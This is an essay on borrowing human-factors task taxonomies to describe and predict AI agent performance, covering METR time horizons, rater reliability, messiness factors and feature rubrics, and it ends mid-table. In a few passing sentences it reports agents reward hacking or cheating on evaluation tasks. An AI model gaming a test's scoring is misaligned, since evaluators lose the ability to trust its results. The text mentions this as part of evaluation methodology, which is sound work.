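# Task taxonomies from human factors as descriptions of AI agent evaluations

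## What a description of an agent's task has to do

A task taxonomy describes and classifies tasks by stated dimensions or categories, such as how many steps they have or how much reasoning they require. Researchers in industrial psychology and in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and systems, have built such taxonomies since the 1960s to apply what they learned about performance on one task to another. People who test AI agents have much the same problem. An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and seeing the results of its actions. Testers can find out whether an agent finishes the tasks they have, but they also want to know which features of those tasks decided the outcome, so that they can draw conclusions about tasks nobody has tried. Most testers write their own lists of features. Whether the older taxonomies would serve them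 better depends on what an agent evaluation measures and what a description of the task could add to it.

### How an evaluation works

In the invoice task, an invented example, an agent gets a code repository, a terminal and a complaint that some invoices are wrong by one cent. It must find the cause, fix the code and correct the stored records. Nobody can undo the correction. Hidden tests check both the code and the records. An expert needs four hours for the job.

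To run this, an evaluator needs a model, which on its own only turns text into more text, and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the terminal and returns the output to the model, repeating this until the agent stops or reaches a limit. The evaluator also has to build an environment (here the repository, the stored invoices and the terminal) and a way of scoring what the agent leaves behind. The same model in a different scaffold is a different agent and may get a different result. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives the model and the scaffold separate ability scores and adds them together.

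METR, a research non-profit, runs some of the best-known evaluations of this kind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's process, which takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. Then they launch six independent runs on every task in a larger set. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which the agent satisfied the scoring without doing the work.

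Ge and colleagues note that the test cases used for scoring often check for things that aren't in the problem statement, while other tests let inadequate solutions pass. In the invoice task, a test that checked only the code would pass an agent that had left every stored record wrong.

### What an average success rate leaves out

Evaluators usually report the share of tasks an agent solved. If an agent solved 60 out of 100, it would be reasonable to give it a 60% chance of solving another task drawn at random from the same pool. That estimate may not apply to the invoice task, which did not come from that pool and may be longer, or leave less room for mistakes, than any task in it.

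An average success rate is a poor guide to any one task, even a task much like those in the pool. METR reports that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded in every run on roughly a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and on how long the task takes a person, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the apparent luck in an agent's record therefore comes from the task, or from the match between task and agent, and somebody with the right description might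 have predicted it.

A top score on a general capabilities index doesn't establish that a model can do an employee's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index.

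An average also mixes up how good the agent is with how hard the tasks were. Psychologists who design exams met this long ago and separate the two with an item response model, which gives the chance of success as a function of the performer's ability minus the task's difficulty. In the one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, the formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

where θ is the agent's ability and d the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is one half. An agent one point above the task succeeds about 73% of the time, and one two points above it about 88%. To fit the model, a statistician takes a table of which agents solved which tasks and looks for the abilities and difficulties that best account for it.

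However, a new task has no difficulty score until several agents have attempted it, and running agents costs money. Ge and colleagues cite a cost of $350 to $500 to run an average agent on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. Anyone who wants to know the difficulty beforehand has to estimate it from a description of the task.

### Human time and the time horizon

The most widely used description of a task is a single number, human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) lists examples ranging from three seconds (pick the shell script out of four file names) through 56 minutes (write a program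 that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples) to eight hours (make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster).

They then define an agent's time horizon as the human time of tasks on which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually half. They find it by fitting a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−b(log h − log t))

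Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response model again, with the logarithm of human time in place of the difficulty and a slope added. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than those at 50%. With a ratio of five, an agent would need a 20-hour horizon to have an 80% chance on the four-hour invoice task under this formula.

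The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, by how many hours they take people. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In the 2025 paper, the best model, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) updated METR's measurements with a set of tasks that included much longer ones. Horizons were now doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing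 a report in The Information).

The growth rate is more certain than any one of these horizons. Human times for long tasks are expensive to collect. When METR (2026) announced an enlarged set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable choices of curve would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and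 raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Human time is a good description of METR's software tasks overall. Kwa and colleagues found that its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates, but their tasks ran from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure would distinguish tasks that far apart. Human time is less informative over narrower ranges. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. Within that range, knowing that one task takes a person five times as long as another hardly helps predict which will be harder for an agent. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

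### Coverage

A fuller description of a task takes more work, and three criteria help determine whether it is worth that work. The first is coverage, the share of relevant tasks, and of relevant differences between tasks, that a taxonomy can express. A taxonomy can do well on one part and badly on the other. Human time applies to nearly any task a person can finish, but it expresses only one difference between tasks. It describes the invoice task as "four hours", the same as a four-hour programming job in which the agent can undo every step and run the real tests any number of times.

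METR added tasks that call for judgment in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An evaluator can state how many hours a person takes to design an evaluation, just as for fixing a bug, but that number doesn't show whether a program can check the answer.

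### Inter-rater reliability

Inter-rater reliability is how closely independent raters agree when they score the same task. It matters for any description based on judgment, whether the rater is a psychologist scoring how much memory a job demands or a METR researcher scoring how "messy" a task is. Even measured times depend on who does the work. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix issues from METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

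The usual measure of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between tasks rather than from raters disagreeing about the same task. Suppose raters score many tasks from 0 to 7 for the reasoning they demand. If the variance between tasks is 0.6 and the variance between raters scoring the same task is 1.4, the intraclass correlation is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.4), or 0.30. At that level, one rater's score for the invoice task depends mostly on who the rater is.

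Averaging helps, since the raters' errors partly cancel. With k raters the error variance shrinks to a k-th of its size while the variance between tasks stays put. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean, where r is the reliability of a single rater:

reliability of the mean of k raters = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A single-rater reliability of 0.30 becomes about 0.68 for the mean of five raters and 0.90 for the mean of 20. A study that reports 0.90 may therefore have used excellent scales, or poor ones with many raters, so readers need to know the number of raters before comparing that figure with others. For an evaluator who plans to have one colleague score each task, the single-rater value is the relevant one.

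The formula assumes that raters err independently. If they all misread a scale in the same way, adding more raters doesn't correct the mistake. This is a particular concern when a language model scores tasks using a feature rubric, which is a list of task features with rules for scoring each one. Twenty runs of the same model may agree closely and still share the same error.

Poor reliability also limits prediction. If rating errors are unrelated to the outcome, a score's correlation with performance cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. The maximum is therefore about 0.55 for the single rater above, 0.83 for the panel of five and 0.95 for the panel of 20. A highly reliable score may still fail to predict performance. Raters could count the words in the invoice task's instructions and agree perfectly, but the count might have no bearing on whether an agent succeeds.

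### Predictive validity

Predictive validity is how well scores given to a task in advance predict performance on it. When the outcome is a quantity, such as the success rate on each task, researchers often report the multiple correlation, R. This is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum of the feature scores that best fits them. The square of R is the share of variation in the outcomes that the features jointly account for, so an R of 0.7 means they account for about half.

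Long lists of features inflate R, because adding a feature can never lower it in the sample used to fit the weights, even if the feature is pure noise. With 20 meaningless features and only 30 tasks, R would be around 0.8 by chance. A high R from a small study means little until someone tests the same weights on new tasks.

A single run either passes or fails, and the usual measure of how well a predictor anticipates this is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With four successes and five failures there are 20 pairs to compare, and a predictor that orders 15 of them correctly has an AUC of 0.75. Because the AUC depends only on the order, a predictor that gave every success a 51% chance and every failure 50% would score 1, though its percentages would be useless for deciding whether to trust an agent with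 stored invoices.

Predictions based only on how strong each agent is can also reach an AUC above 0.5, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones on almost any task. Ge and colleagues therefore compare their predictions with a baseline that gives each agent its average success rate on every task. They hold out some of the tasks, learn from the others how features relate to difficulty, and predict the results on the held-out tasks. Predictions from task features beat the baseline on all four coding benchmarks they used.

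A borrowed taxonomy has to predict success better than human time does, and not only better than the average success rate, because human time already predicts a good deal on software tasks. The improvement a description brings beyond a simpler predictor is called incremental validity. Twenty carefully rated scales would not be worth the raters' effort if together they amounted to a rough guess at human time. A taxonomy might do better on tasks like the invoice task, which takes an expert four hours whether or not the correction to the records is permanent. If agents fail more often on four-hour tasks with a permanent step than on four-hour tasks without one, a scale for reversibility would improve on a forecast based on human time alone.

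## Four things a task description can describe

An evaluator could describe the invoice task in four ways: by properties of the task itself, such as whether an agent can undo a step; by what an agent does while working on it; by the functions any successful agent must carry out; or by the abilities the work requires. By the late 1960s psychologists had sorted the existing task descriptions into these four kinds and were arguing about which to use. Much of the argument took place in and around one American research project.

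### The problem behind the AIR project

In September 1967 the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a non-profit organisation, began a five-year project to develop a taxonomy of human performance. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, funded the project, and the psychologist Edwin Fleishman led it. In *Development of a Taxonomy of Human Performance*, a title that the project's reports share, Fleishman, Kinkade and Chambers (1968) explain that designers had collected masses of data on how people performed in different systems, but had few rules for deciding which data applied to the next system. Similarly, laboratory researchers might know how heat affected performance on one task but not whether it would have the same effect on another.

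The usual vocabulary didn't help, because "problem solving" was too broad and "rotates knob control" too narrow. Farina and Wheaton (1971) wrote in a later report of the same title that researchers could safely carry results over from one task to another only if the two were almost identical. An evaluator faces the same difficulty when they know that an agent can repair the invoice code and want to know whether it could repair a payroll program.

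For another of the project's reports, Wheaton (1968) reviewed about 50 earlier studies and papers. Most called for a taxonomy or sketched one, but few classified any tasks with it. He grouped the proposals by what they described, following Hackman's *Toward Understanding the Role of Tasks in Behavioral Research* (1968). Hackman had taken most of his labels from the social psychologists Joseph McGrath and Irwin Altman.

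### The four bases

Behaviour description records what performers actually do. Ernest McCormick, an industrial psychologist, developed a questionnaire on which an analyst rates 189 elements, such as handling objects or dealing with customers, by their relevance to a job. Sidney Fine described jobs by similar activities, including analysing data and negotiating with people. For the invoice task, a description could come from the log of one run, in which the agent searched the code for rounding functions, opened six files, changed two lines, ran the tests three times and ran a script that rewrote 400 records. Another agent may leave a completely different log. The analyst also has to choose a level of detail, since the same event could be recorded as "typed a command", "ran the tests" or "checked the repair".

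Behaviour requirements are the functions a performer must carry out to reach a stated standard. Robert Gagné and Robert B. Miller, a psychologist at IBM, were early proponents. Miller's 1966 list consists of scanning, identifying relevant cues, interpreting them, short-term memory, long-term memory, decision making and problem solving, and a physical response. In the invoice task, an agent must scan the code for places where it rounds amounts, identify which invoices are wrong, work out which rule would cause those errors, remember which causes it has excluded, decide which records to change, and change them. This description fits many different logs. Miller conceded that such terms are ambiguous when applied to real activities and "lack handles for quantification". Two analysts could agree that the invoice task needs decision making but have no way to state how much.

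Ability requirements are the kinds and amounts of lasting personal abilities that a task calls for. L. L. Thurstone, J. P. Guilford and Fleishman drew up lists of such abilities using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The researcher treats each group as a sign of one underlying ability and names the ability after studying what the tests have in common. An analyst might decide that the invoice task needs a lot of deductive reasoning, a fair amount of written comprehension, some facility with numbers and no manual dexterity. Wheaton doubted that even trained judges could make such decisions well. Factor analysis identifies a group of tests, but usually only the researcher who had named the ability knew what in a task calls on it.

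Task characteristics are properties of the task itself, independent of anyone's activities or abilities. Paul Fitts, Lawrence Stolurow and T. E. Cotterman were among the first to try describing tasks this way. AIR's version divided a task into an explicit goal, procedures, input stimuli, responses, and the relations between stimuli and responses. In the invoice task, the goal is correct code and records. The inputs are the complaint, the repository and the stored invoices, and the responses are terminal commands. The agent cannot see the tests that determine its score or reverse the correction to the records.

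The invoice task has no procedures, however, because the complaint leaves the method to the agent. On a strict reading of Farina and Wheaton, who required all five parts, it isn't a task. That would be a serious gap, since people often give agents a goal without a method. Hackman's broader definition requires some stimulus material plus instructions about the goal, the operations or both. It covers both "Make this broken radio work again" and the invoice task.

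### Operator, environment and task

The AIR team called its model of performance POET, after performance, operator, environment and task:

P = f(O, E, T)

Performance (P) depends on who performs the task (O), the task itself (T), and outside conditions such as noise, drugs or the amount of practice (E). If two experiments give different results, the cause may be any of the three. The team thought psychologists could already describe people and conditions fairly well, so it concentrated on tasks.

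To isolate the effect of the task, a researcher has the same people perform several tasks under the same conditions and scores them all by the same measure. Any difference between the average scores should then come from the tasks. Farina and Wheaton proposed to predict those averages from ratings of the tasks:

predicted mean performance = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₙXₙ

Each X is a task's rating on one characteristic, and each a is a weight fitted to the data. The first trials gave encouraging correlations. One equation can't combine reaction times with percentages of correct answers, so the researcher needs a separate equation for each kind of measure. Evaluators of agents largely avoid this problem because most of their tasks end in success or failure, although passing a lenient test isn't the same achievement as passing a strict one.

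In an agent evaluation, the model roughly corresponds to the operator, the scaffold to the environment, and the task to the task. The scaffold fits worst. Environmental noise acts on a pilot who already has memory and skills, whereas a scaffold gives the model memory and tools, so it also belongs partly to the operator. Ge and colleagues treat it that way when they add a scaffold's ability score to a model's. A scaffold also contains instructions, which Hackman counts as part of the task. "Run the tests before you finish" would belong to the scaffold if every task came with it, and to the task if it appeared only in the complaint about the invoices. The word "environment" is also confusing because evaluators use it for the repository, the stored invoices and the terminal, most of which the AIR team would have assigned to the task. Limits on running time or the number of attempts are closer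 to what the team meant.

The method suits agents better than people. A person who performs 20 tasks in a row learns and gets tired, whereas an evaluator can start every agent run with the same model, the same scaffold and an empty memory. Differences in success between tasks then come from the tasks and from chance, and repeated runs reduce the part due to chance. But the fitted weights hold only for the agents whose data was used to fit them. A step that can't be undone might make one model fail more often and have no effect on another.

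### Hackman's argument against describing tasks by behaviour

Hackman wanted to know how tasks affect what people do. For that purpose, he argued, behaviour description cannot work:

1. To find out how tasks affect behaviour, a researcher must treat the task as the cause and the behaviour as the effect.
2. The description of the cause must not consist of the effect it is supposed to predict.
3. Behaviour description describes a task by the behaviour that people show when they perform it.
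4. Behaviour description therefore cannot show how tasks affect behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator labels the invoice task "a task on which agents forget the stored records" and predicts that agents will forget them. The prediction may well come true, but the evaluator has learned nothing about why agents forget.

The argument is sound for a single group of performers, but the second premise is less of an obstacle when one group's behaviour is used to predict another's. Human time is a behaviour description, since it records how long people took, and it predicts agents' success quite well. A difficulty score estimated from older agents' results can likewise help predict a new agent's results. Neither prediction is circular, but neither number identifies which feature of the task made it difficult, which is what Hackman wanted to know.

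He made a milder version of the same objection to ability requirements, which he thought describe the performer rather than the task. He did not object to behaviour requirements, because they depend only on what the task demands. In one of his examples, a person judges whether each card in a series is an instance of a concept, and the hidden rule is that only cards with curved lines count. The rule determines which answers are correct, whoever gives them, but it can't influence the person's behaviour until they begin to learn it. Similarly, the hidden tests in the invoice task determine which repairs count, but the agent has only the complaint to guide it.

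Ability theorists could appeal to this exemption. If it is a fact about the invoice task that somebody must decide which records to change, it seems equally a fact that the task takes a lot of deductive reasoning. Ability theorists can also draw on Fleishman and colleagues, who treat abilities as intervening variables between the characteristics of a task and the performance that results. On this view, an ability is distinct from the behaviour that the researcher wants to predict. Researchers identify it from scores on other tasks, and a rater can judge how much of it a new task needs before anyone attempts that task. Abilities can also connect tasks that have little in common on the surface. Spatial visualisation, for example, is related to performance in aerial navigation, blueprint reading and dentistry.

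I find no circle in this as long as the ratings come from reading the task.

A rater who gives the invoice task a high reasoning score because agents keep failing it reintroduces the circularity. The abilities a task needs also depend on how the performer approaches it. An agent that finds the fault by reading the code needs deduction, while one that tries every rounding rule until the invoices match mostly needs computing time. Behaviour requirements depend on the approach in the same way.

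Task characteristics avoid these problems, but it is hard to predict behaviour from them. Altman responded to a list of a task's physical properties with "so what?", because he knew of no rules for predicting behaviour from such properties. The list could also be extended indefinitely. Hackman accepted that this might make the approach impractical, but thought researchers should keep trying until data showed that it was. Wheaton also preferred task characteristics, combined with a description of the operator. The AIR project developed scales for abilities, scales for task characteristics, and a third system based on information theory, rather than relying on one approach.

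Even a perfect list of characteristics would describe only the task as assigned. Hackman pointed out that people reinterpret a task before they start, depending on how well they understand it, whether they accept it, what they want and what they have done before. He counted this reinterpretation as part of performance. An agent that takes the complaint about invoices as a request to repair the code, and never changes the stored records, has misinterpreted the task, even if it programs well.

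### Judging a taxonomy by its use

Miller (1971), by then a consultant to the AIR project, argued in his own report for it that people should judge a taxonomy as a tool, by what it helps them do and the resources it requires. He had in mind designers who must decide how many people a system needs, whom to select and how to train them. He wanted to know how long a taxonomy took to learn, whether it led users to overlook good options or notice new ones, and whether it helped them reach roughly the right solution. He considered agreement among users desirable, but no substitute for usefulness.

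Miller outlined an experiment in which students trained in a taxonomy would compete with a control group on design problems, then dismissed it as absurd in practice. He thought counting the taxonomy's users by a given date was more practical, though he admitted that sales campaigns affect adoption. Evaluators of agents have a better test, because they can use a taxonomy to forecast results and then check the forecasts. However, this only tests whether the taxonomy is useful for forecasting, and an evaluator may also want to use it to choose a varied benchmark.

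These two purposes call for different samples of tasks. Miller had noticed in simulation exercises that testers looking for weaknesses should pick the circumstances most likely to expose them, while testers who want the chance of success in real use need a representative sample. Suppose that 2% of the jobs a company would give an agent include a permanent step, and that the agent succeeds on 40% of those jobs and 80% of the rest. A representative benchmark of 100 tasks would give an average of about 79%, which is the success rate the company should expect, but would include only two tasks with a permanent step, too few to reveal the weakness. A benchmark with 50 tasks of each kind would reveal it clearly, but the average would be 60%, far below the agent's success rate on the company's jobs.

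A description that records whether each task includes a permanent step largely resolves this. The evaluator can then weight the two success rates from the balanced benchmark 98 to 2 and get back to 79%, so the same tasks serve both purposes.

Agreeing on which features to record is harder. If long tasks nearly always involve many files, a forecaster needs only one of those two features. Someone building a varied benchmark should record both and look for long tasks with few files, so that it is possible to tell which feature causes the failures. The two uses also require different levels of precision. Wheaton observed that categories may be enough for indexing studies, but that predicting the effect of a change in a task requires features measured by degree. For example, a benchmark builder who wants to include tasks with a permanent step only needs to know whether a task has one, while a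 forecaster may need to know how many records the step affects.

Counting the labels on which two tasks match is also a poor way to check that a benchmark is varied. Wheaton imagined two tasks scored on 100 descriptors, where 90 apply to neither task and each of the other ten applies to only one. The tasks match on 90% of the descriptors but have no feature in common. A benchmark builder who adds dozens of rare labels will therefore make almost any two tasks look alike. Miller would have preferred a single set of terms for every purpose, but he suspected that a useful taxonomy might need several.

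## The feature lists evaluators write for themselves

Evaluators of AI agents rarely start from these older systems. They look at where their agents fail, list the features that seem responsible, and score their tasks on those features. Researchers have checked three recent rubrics of this kind against agents' results. One was moderately related to success, one was almost unrelated, and one predicted success well on new tasks. The three rubrics overlap a good deal, so part of the difference must come from what the researchers were trying to predict.

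### METR's messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues read failed runs and noticed that agents struggled in "messy" conditions, especially when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function and penalized every probe. In another task, agents had a guide to a programming interface stored on their machine, but they typically guessed at the commands and opened the guide only after an error.

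The team then listed 16 factors that they expected to distinguish real work from their test tasks and to affect agents' performance. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors each task had, and the task's messiness score was the number of factors marked, from 0 to 16. The table condenses the definitions and applies them to the invoice task.

| Factor | Present if | Invoice task |
|---|---|---|
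| Real-life source | the task is a complete real job, or represents one, and nobody has simplified it | yes |
| Limited resource | success depends on careful use of something irreplaceable, such as a fixed number of guesses | no |
| Not easily resettable | the agent cannot easily get back to the starting state | yes |
| Irreversible mistakes available | a weak human performer would have more than a 20% chance of a permanent, costly mistake in the first half of the work | unclear |
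| Dynamic environment | things that matter to success change even if the agent does nothing | no |
| Difficult counterfactuals | the agent cannot easily tell its own effects from other causes | no |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a person has to judge part of the result | no |
| Implicit generalisation | a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring checks for this | unclear |
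| Non-explicit scoring | the agent lacks information about the scoring that would affect what it should do | unclear |
| Weaknesses exploited | an opponent takes advantage of the agent's mistakes | no |
| No verification provided | the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer | yes |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must coordinate with others or manage several processes at once | no |
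| Self-modification | the agent must change its own code or build itself a tool | no |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks | no |
| Information seeking | the agent must find out things it could not know beforehand | yes |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty | no |

The invoice task scores four if a rater counts only the factors that clearly apply, and seven if the rater also counts the unclear ones. The factor for irreversible mistakes is unclear because of its halfway rule. The person doing the task corrects the records only in the last half hour and so cannot ruin them in the first two hours. A rater could therefore mark the factor absent, even though the most important step in the task is permanent.

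METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. The team compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from the time it takes humans. Each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that human time didn't explain. On those figures, agents should do six or seven points worse on the invoice task than on a four-hour task of average messiness if the invoice task scores four, and about 31 points worse if it scores seven. The rater's judgment on three factors can therefore change the forecast by 24 points.

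Kwa and colleagues don't report how closely the three raters agreed. They did measure agreement on a related job, grading solutions to issues from METR's own code. The maintainers' grades correlated at about 0.9, and those of outside contractors at only 0.5 to 0.6. People who know the work well may be much more reliable raters than people who don't.

Agents did worse on messy tasks but improved on them just as fast. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the less messy half. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that no model got above 30% on the messier half overall, and argues that METR should perhaps have made this its headline result, since messy tasks are closer to real work. That figure reflects length as well as messiness, because METR's messier tasks tended to be longer and very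 few short ones were messy. The narrow range of messiness scores is a bigger problem. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, higher than any task they had, so neither the eight-point penalty nor the steady improvement can safely be extrapolated to work that messy.

They also warn that they chose the factors partly with current models' weaknesses in mind, and included only factors they expected to make tasks harder. This probably exaggerates the relation between messiness and failure, and adjusting for messiness may work less well for models much older or newer than those of early 2025.

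In one experiment, making a task messier seemed to help the agent. The original task asked for a fact from "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of nested folders. In the messier version, the team gave the files and folders meaningless names and told the agent only to look through the resources. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. Without those words, it searched more widely. The team changed the names and the instructions together, so the meaningless names may not have helped. But a rater who used a general factor for disorganised files would have wrongly predicted a lower success rate, as would anyone who relied on human time.

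### A longer list with almost no signal

A researcher working with METR's task data in 2026 tested a longer list, hoping to explain why agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others. Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) offered one popular explanation, arguing that agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. An agent can write its own tests for such a task and keep improving its work against them, so it can recover from most of its mistakes. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's.

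The researcher gave GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, access to each task's environment and the tools an agent attempting the task would have, then told it to explore the environment and grade the task. The rubric had 20 yes-or-no factors, six combinations of them, and three graded scores, including one for creativity from 1 to 10. Several factors concerned checking, such as whether the agent can easily find out its exact score any number of times. Others asked whether the agent can recover from any state it reaches, whether a team could divide up the work, whether known approaches are enough, and whether the task resembles tasks models train on.

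By Greenblatt's criteria, the invoice task is the kind on which agents excel. An agent can recalculate the invoices on a copy and count how many are right, and rounding errors are an old problem with known remedies. The task is nevertheless messier than average by METR's list.

To see whether a factor added anything to human time, the researcher took what the time horizon curve had failed to predict:

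residual = predicted success rate − actual success rate

If an agent's curve gives it a 70% chance of success on four-hour tasks, but it solves the invoice task in 40% of its runs, the residual is 0.30. A positive residual means the task was harder for the agent than its length suggested. The researcher averaged the residuals of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. The researcher then related these averages to each factor using their correlation, the difference in average residual between tasks with and without the factor, and how often the factor correctly indicated whether a task was harder or easier than expected.

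Before running the full analysis, the researcher registered the three factors that looked most promising. One applied to tasks where progress was easy to check and no new ideas were needed. Another applied to tasks that an agent could solve by improving its score step by step with known approaches, or that were routine enough not to require this. All three had small, uncertain effects, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected.

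If 25 independent factors have no real effect and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, there is a 72% chance that at least one will. The researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of 25 factors must be significant at 0.2% rather than 5%. Only the factor for known approaches passed in the expected direction, and only barely, on one of the three measures. The correction is very strict when factors overlap as much as these do, but few were significant even without it.

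The researcher still believes that agents are much better at some tasks than others, and offers several reasons why the analysis might have missed the cause. METR's tasks are nearly all software tasks that a program can grade, so they vary little in how easy they are to check. Some factors had vague definitions, yes-or-no answers lost detail, and GPT-5.4 didn't see the solutions. Runs in which a model cheated counted as failures, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. The human completion times are also uncertain. There may also be many causes that are hard to separate.

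The first explanation is plausible, because a factor can matter a great deal across all software work and hardly at all within a benchmark where almost every task has it. Greenblatt's estimate supports this explanation, since he was comparing METR's tasks with a very different set. But his figure is a judgment from experience, and a reply to his post suggested another cause. It argued that large tasks with ready-made tests are also easy to break up, so a big team could finish them even if each member worked for only a few days and knew little about the whole. Greenblatt broadly agreed. The GPT-5.4 rubric had three factors of this sort, and none gave a clear signal on METR's tasks either.

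There may also have been little left to find. Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did than its curve predicted, and these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. They took this as a sign that other features of the tasks affect how all models perform. But errors in the human times would produce the same pattern. If METR's experts were unusually slow on one task, every model would appear to do surprisingly well on it.

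The null result need not conflict with METR's messiness finding, because METR added its factors together, whereas this study tested them mostly one at a time. Suppose 16 equally common factors are unrelated to each other and each correlates at 0.125 with the residual. Their sum then correlates at √16 × 0.125, or 0.5, which is what METR found for messiness. With about 100 tasks, as METR had in 2025, chance moves a correlation by about 0.1, so any one of those factors would look like noise. The models in this study were also newer, and METR's factors suited the weaknesses of older ones. The study gives good reason to doubt that any single factor on its list explains much about METR's tasks, but a weighted sum of them still might.

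### Fifteen features that predict success on coding tasks

Ge and colleagues did use a weighted sum. They first fitted an item response model to agents' results to estimate each task's difficulty, then looked for the weights on 15 features that best reproduced those difficulties. The equation has the same form as Farina and Wheaton's but predicts difficulty instead of average performance. A penalty on large weights keeps the equation from fitting noise. For a new task, the item response model combines the predicted difficulty with an agent's known ability to give the agent's chance of success.

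Claude Opus 4.6 scored 12 of the features after reading the problem statement, the tests and a reference solution. GPT-5.4 explored the repository and scored the last three in the table. These are the versions of the scales for bug fixes:

| Feature | Scale | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution hint | 0–3 | no hint | exact solution given |
| Domain knowledge required | 1–5 | basic Python | obscure or highly specialised knowledge |
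| Logical reasoning required | 1–5 | mechanical work | deep reasoning about edge cases or system behaviour |
| Atypicality | 1–5 | very common pattern | rare or new pattern |
| Verification difficulty | 1–5 | obvious pass or fail | faults that are rare or depend on timing |
| Error specificity | 1–5 | vague symptoms | exact error message |
| Debugging complexity | 1–5 | obvious cause | deep investigation |
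| Codebase scope | 1–5 | one file or function | the whole system |
| Similar issue likelihood | 0–1 | unusual problem | common kind of bug |
| Side-effect risk | 1–5 | none | critical |
| Edge cases in the tests | 1–5 | typical cases only | thorough coverage |
| Solution complexity | 1–5 | trivial change | change of architecture |
| Fix localisation | 1–5 | many modules | a single function |
| Language complexity | 1–5 | plain Python or simple commands | several languages or exotic tools |
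| Codebase scale | 1–5 | under 100 files | over 10,000 files |

With only two lines of code changed, the invoice task would score low on solution complexity and high on fix localisation. The complaint describes a precise symptom but gives no hint of the cause. The scores would barely reflect the permanent correction. Side-effect risk comes closest, but for bug fixes that scale covers changes that break other people's software.

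The team tested the features on SWE-bench Verified and three other benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has harder repairs, GSO tests whether agents can make programs run faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has tasks done at a command line. For the first four rows below, the team held out some of a benchmark's tasks. For the last two, they held out the whole benchmark and fitted the weights on the other three. The figures are AUCs, and the ceiling comes from an item response model already fitted to the results it was predicting.

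| Held out | Average success rate only | 15 features | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| Tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| Tasks in GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
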